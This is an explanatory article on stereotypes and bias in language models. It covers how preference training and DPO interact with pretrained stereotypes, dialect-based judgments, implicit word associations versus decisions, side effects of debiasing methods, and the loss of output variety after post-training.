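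Resnik presents the idea as a direction for research and describes no working language model built this way. Resnik does not propose returning to hand-written definitions, which he says failed in their own way. The program that translates logic problems into formulas for a theorem prover is related, because it keeps beliefs about whales or mammals from affecting the proof. But it protects only one step of reasoning, whereas Resnik's proposal would change how a model represents words in general.

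Resnik accepts that such models might be less useful, at least for a while. In an interview for Maryland Today's *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems ‘Whack-a-Mole’-Style, UMD Researcher Says*, he suggested giving meaning and factuality a privileged status in training, but thought fundamental change unlikely because companies have invested so much money in the current approach.

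## Correcting stereotypes after pretraining, and what is lost

Companies have kept the approach that Resnik criticizes and try to correct stereotypes after pretraining. One common method is to ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to write more answers like the preferred one. The trained model's output also depends on how probable each answer was before this training, so a stronger stereotype takes a stronger preference to remove.

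### The reward needed to offset a stereotype

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard procedure. A model that has learned from example answers writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks one. From many such choices, a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts what people choose:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

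Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to maximize

average reward − β · D(new model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the version from before this stage, D is the KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. As in training on checked answers, the optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

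Suppose the reference model is nine times as likely to make the nurse in a story a woman as a man. After training, the odds are

9 · exp((r_woman − r_man) / β)

The two stories are equally likely only if the story about a man has a reward that is higher by β · ln 9, or about 2.2β. With β = 0.1, this gap is 0.22, so raters would have to choose the story about a man 55% of the time. With β = 1, they would have to choose it 90% of the time.

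If raters have no preference, the odds stay at 9 to 1. This is likely, because nothing is wrong with any single story about a female nurse, and raters compare only two stories at a time, which is too few to show the pattern. A fixed bonus for the less common version would not solve this, because a bonus of 2.2β, which makes odds of 9 to 1 even, also turns odds of 3 to 1 into 1 to 3.

According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, because without it the optimal model would always give the answer with the highest reward, even if other answers scored almost as well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes the penalty as counteracting a pressure that comes from maximizing reward, without removing it.

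Developers now often weaken or drop the penalty in reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues removed it for Olmo 3, a step they call common practice, and report that training remained stable. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty's strength by subject and finds that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. *FG-ExPO* (2026) proposes weakening the penalty when the model is failing and strengthening it when the model is doing well.

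Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It has the same optimum as training with one, so the reference model still matters. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) points out that Olmo 3's preference training used DPO, and *Thomson* (2026) uses it to correct habits such as inventing sources. The calculation for the nurse story therefore still describes a stage of current training.

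### Judgments based on dialect

Raters can easily mark down an insulting statement about a named group, but they may not notice a prejudice that appears only when a model reacts to the way someone writes. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested for this by adapting the matched-guise method from sociolinguistics, in which people judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They gave models texts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and in Standard American English, and measured the probability the models assigned to various traits as descriptions of the writer. In one version, the paired texts had the same meaning.

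Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues recount in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) that the models associated African American Vernacular English with more negative traits, such as "dirty" and "lazy". Neither larger models nor training on human feedback solved the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the same models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes of African Americans when a prompt named the group explicitly. The contrast was strongest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

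One would expect this if raters rewarded respectful statements about named groups and rarely saw judgments based on dialect. The reward may even favor the wrong answer. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes a study in which reward models often ranked texts in African American Language lower and were on average 4% less accurate on them.

Kondapally and colleagues tested three later models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, on 2,019 tweets in AAVE and on standard English versions that paid workers had written. The models scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When they rated the tweets separately, all three gave the standard versions more favorable scores on nearly every trait. To measure the gap, the researchers divided the average difference between paired scores by the standard deviation of those differences. The gap was between 0.59 and 0.69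 for articulateness, a moderate effect, and below 0.2 for determination.

Showing both versions in the same prompt widened the gaps, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialects widened them further in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, whereas in the 2024 study the models were more positive when the prompt named the group. The two studies asked for different judgments, so this does not show that newer models have become worse. Rewriting a casual tweet in standard English may also make it more formal, which could explain part of the gap in articulateness.

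### Word associations in models that pass bias tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar contrast without using dialect. On a standard test whose questions gave too little information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly answered that it could not tell 98% of the time. The researchers then gave models lists of words and asked them to write one of two group labels after each. They scored the answers as follows:

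bias = (share of the first label's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of the second label's words that fit) − 1

The score is 0 for an even mixture and 1 for a perfect match with the stereotype. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven school subjects, five of them in the humanities, and "boy" after seven others, five of them in science. That answer scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones, for a score of 1.

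The study covered eight models from 2023 and 2024, 21 stereotypes and 33,600 prompts. On average, the models showed 19 of the stereotypes, and larger models tended to show them more strongly. The models associated gay people with positive words, so not every bias was against a disadvantaged group. Bai and colleagues found similar biases in the newer GPT-4o. *RPAM* (2026), which measures associations differently, detected every stereotype it tested in both the pretrained version of Mistral and the version trained to follow instructions.

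The word lists do not show how strong an association is. The prompt offers no neutral option, and half the words fit each side of the stereotype, so the stereotype is the most obvious way to sort them. A model might follow the stereotype here without relying on it in other tasks.

### Whether associations predict decisions

Bai and colleagues therefore also asked the models to make decisions. In one task, a model wrote profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. GPT-4 tended to choose Ben for management. The models' decisions followed 19 of the 21 stereotypes on average, but less strongly than their word lists did. The models declined to make about 20% of the decisions but did not decline any of the word lists.

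Again, asking a model to compare two people brought out more bias than asking it to judge one. When asked only whether a female student should study science, GPT-4 favored it in 91% of its answers, compared with 100% for the humanities.

To see whether the two tests were related, the researchers gave GPT-4 both in a single prompt. For each one-point increase in the association score, the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group were 2.68 times as high. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the probability would be 73% at a score of 1. However, GPT-4's word list was in its context when it made the decision, which could have created some of the connection. The decisions also used the same groups and ideas as the lists, so they may not represent real hiring or lending.

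Other studies give mixed results on whether association scores predict behavior. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes an experiment in which association scores for neutral words correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the model later wrote. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.22 between association scores and altruistic behavior, which was not statistically significant. That study did not concern stereotypes, and 42% of its models had nearly the maximum association score, which left little variation to compare with behavior.

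Association tests seem to predict a model's decisions best when the decisions closely resemble the test. Bai and colleagues recommend using them as a first sign of a possible problem. Someone who wants to know whether a model treats loan applicants fairly still has to test its loan decisions.

### Side effects of removing one stereotype

Preference training acts on whole answers, but researchers can also target one kind of stereotype directly. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried four ways of doing this in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, using ten models with one to seven billion parameters. Each run targeted stereotypes about race, religion, gender or profession, and the researchers then tested the model for all four kinds of stereotype.

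They used StereoSet, a collection of short contexts with three possible continuations. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", for example, one continuation fits a stereotype, one contradicts it, and one is about dogs. The coherence score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives at least one of the two relevant continuations a higher probability than the irrelevant one. The stereotype score is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, and 50 is ideal. A combined score penalizes both kinds of failure:

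combined score = coherence · min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Here S is the stereotype score. A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has a combined score of 72. If debiasing lowers the stereotype score to 52 but also lowers coherence to 70, the combined score falls to about 67, even though the model is less biased.

The table shows how often each method lowered the stereotype score in the category it targeted.

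| Method | What it changes | Runs with a lower stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| Logit steering | Removes a "bias direction" from the vectors in one layer | 35% |
| Activation patching | Removes the same direction in the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Prompting | Tells the model to avoid the stereotype | 45% |
| BiasEdit | Edits parameters to make the stereotype and its opposite equally probable | 72.5% |

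A random change would lower the score about half the time, so only BiasEdit clearly did better than chance. The combined score improved significantly in the targeted category in 20.6% of the 160 runs. In the other categories, it worsened significantly in 31.5% of the 480 measurements. When the researchers targeted race, the average score fell by 1.7 points for race and by 3.2 points for profession.

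Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlapping representations. Text about religion, for instance, often concerns ethnicity and gender roles too, so a change to one can affect the others. The side effects can also include lost coherence. In one BiasEdit run, stereotyping fell sharply in a category that the run did not target, but coherence in that category fell by more than 20%.

These results may not apply to large current models, since the smaller models in the study tended to lose more coherence. The largest changes in untargeted categories, both good and bad, were in religion, which had only 78 test examples. Other researchers have criticized StereoSet for errors and for treating some harmless associations as stereotypes.

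### Methods that report little loss

Some methods remove bias with almost no measured loss of performance. *Fairness Mediator* (2025) adjusts a model's internal activations and leaves scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, almost unchanged. The method in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) changes coherence by 0.2 to 1.42 points. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning kept language-understanding scores close to the original models' scores. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) reports no significant loss on MMLU or in instruction following after the diffusion model LLaDA was trained to treat terms for different groups as equally likely.

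Each method's developers produced these figures, and such tests tend to favor the new method over its rivals. *BiasEdit* (2025) reports that its method hardly affected general ability, but the later study on bias unlearning found that BiasEdit significantly reduced coherence in every model. Likewise, *Fairness Mediator* reports that the most effective rival method, fine-tuning on altered text, lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 1.83%. Different models and training examples could explain some of these differences, but a result from an independent group is more informative.

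A correction can lower general test scores only slightly and still fail in other settings. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in AAVE the same score it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the two versions narrowed for about half of the traits. When it compared them side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied with the wording.

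General tests can also miss when a model loses knowledge of real differences between groups. BiasEdit trains a model to give a stereotype and its opposite equal probability, whether or not the groups differ. If 91% of nurses are women, equal probabilities for men and women might be right for choosing which applicants to interview, but they would mislead a hospital estimating how many women's uniforms to order.

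A useful test would be to ask a model what share of nurses are women and also have it judge individual applicants. A good correction would change its judgments without changing its estimate. Bai and colleagues make the related point that a model with no associations about race might be unable to recognize a racist stereotype.

### Fewer different answers

Post-training also reduces the variety of what models write. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure variety by the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens:

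branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

Two equally likely tokens give a branching factor of 2. If one of them has a probability of 90%, the branching factor is about 1.4. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the post-trained models had branching factors two to five times lower than the pretrained ones. The difference was sometimes tenfold at the beginning of an answer, for instance 1.2 instead of 12. Small differences compound with each token, so over ten tokens a branching factor of 4 allows about a million equally likely texts, while a factor of 2 allows only 1,024.

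Variety also fell as an answer went on, but this happened in pretrained models too, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When the researchers replaced the beginning of a model's answer with random tokens, the branching factor rose and then fell again as the model continued. So the decline within an answer comes from the model conditioning on its own text, while post-training lowers variety overall.

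Less variety can have the advantage of making a model's accuracy less sensitive to how freely tokens are sampled. On science and mathematics questions, freer sampling lowered the accuracy of pretrained Llama 3 70B from 78.0% to 63.5%. It lowered the post-trained version's accuracy only from 78.5% to 75.9%, because that version had fewer unlikely tokens to choose from.

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model towards narrow paths that pretraining already created. To test this, they had a pretrained 70-billion-parameter model write an answer, with a small post-trained model supplying a word wherever the large model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor dropped soon afterwards.

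It is less clear which stage of post-training is most responsible for the loss of variety. In the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, training on example answers reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. In a separate set of models, training on example answers lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or reinforcement learning lowered it further to 2.17. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study in which training on example answers preserved variety and DPO reduced it.

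The training examples may explain some of these differences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that training on examples can leave a model with too little or too much variety, depending on the model and the data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that researchers traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

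When a model's answers become less varied, the answer that was already most common may become almost the only one. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes research in which models reduced the many possible portrayals of an identity group to a narrow, stereotyped one. Preference training could therefore lead a model to make the nurse in a story a woman even more often, although no rater asked for this.

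### Raters' taste for typical text

One reason may be that people prefer familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a pretrained model considered it more probable. The researchers represent this by splitting the reward into two parts:

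reward = quality + α · log(reference probability)

They estimated α at 0.57 using one pretrained model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal model gives

new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality/β)

Any α above zero makes probable answers more probable. If α equaled β, the exponent would be 2, and the odds between two equally good stories would rise from 9:1 to 81:1.

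This also raises the reward advantage the story about a man needs to offset the stereotype, from 2.2β to 2.2 · (β + α). Weakening the penalty reduces β but not α, so the required advantage never falls below 2.2α. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help either if the new raters had the same taste.

The evidence for this taste is a correlation. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be easier for a pretrained model to predict, so some of the effect may be a preference for better writing. The explanation also applies only to training stages that use preferences, so it cannot account for why the OLMo 2 models lost variety while training on example answers.

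*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that needs no further training. A user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of just one. In tests of creative writing, this made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety in the researchers' other tests. The method recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's variety. But it is meant to restore the proportions learned in pretraining, so even if it worked perfectly, nine out of ten nurses in the earlier example would still be women.
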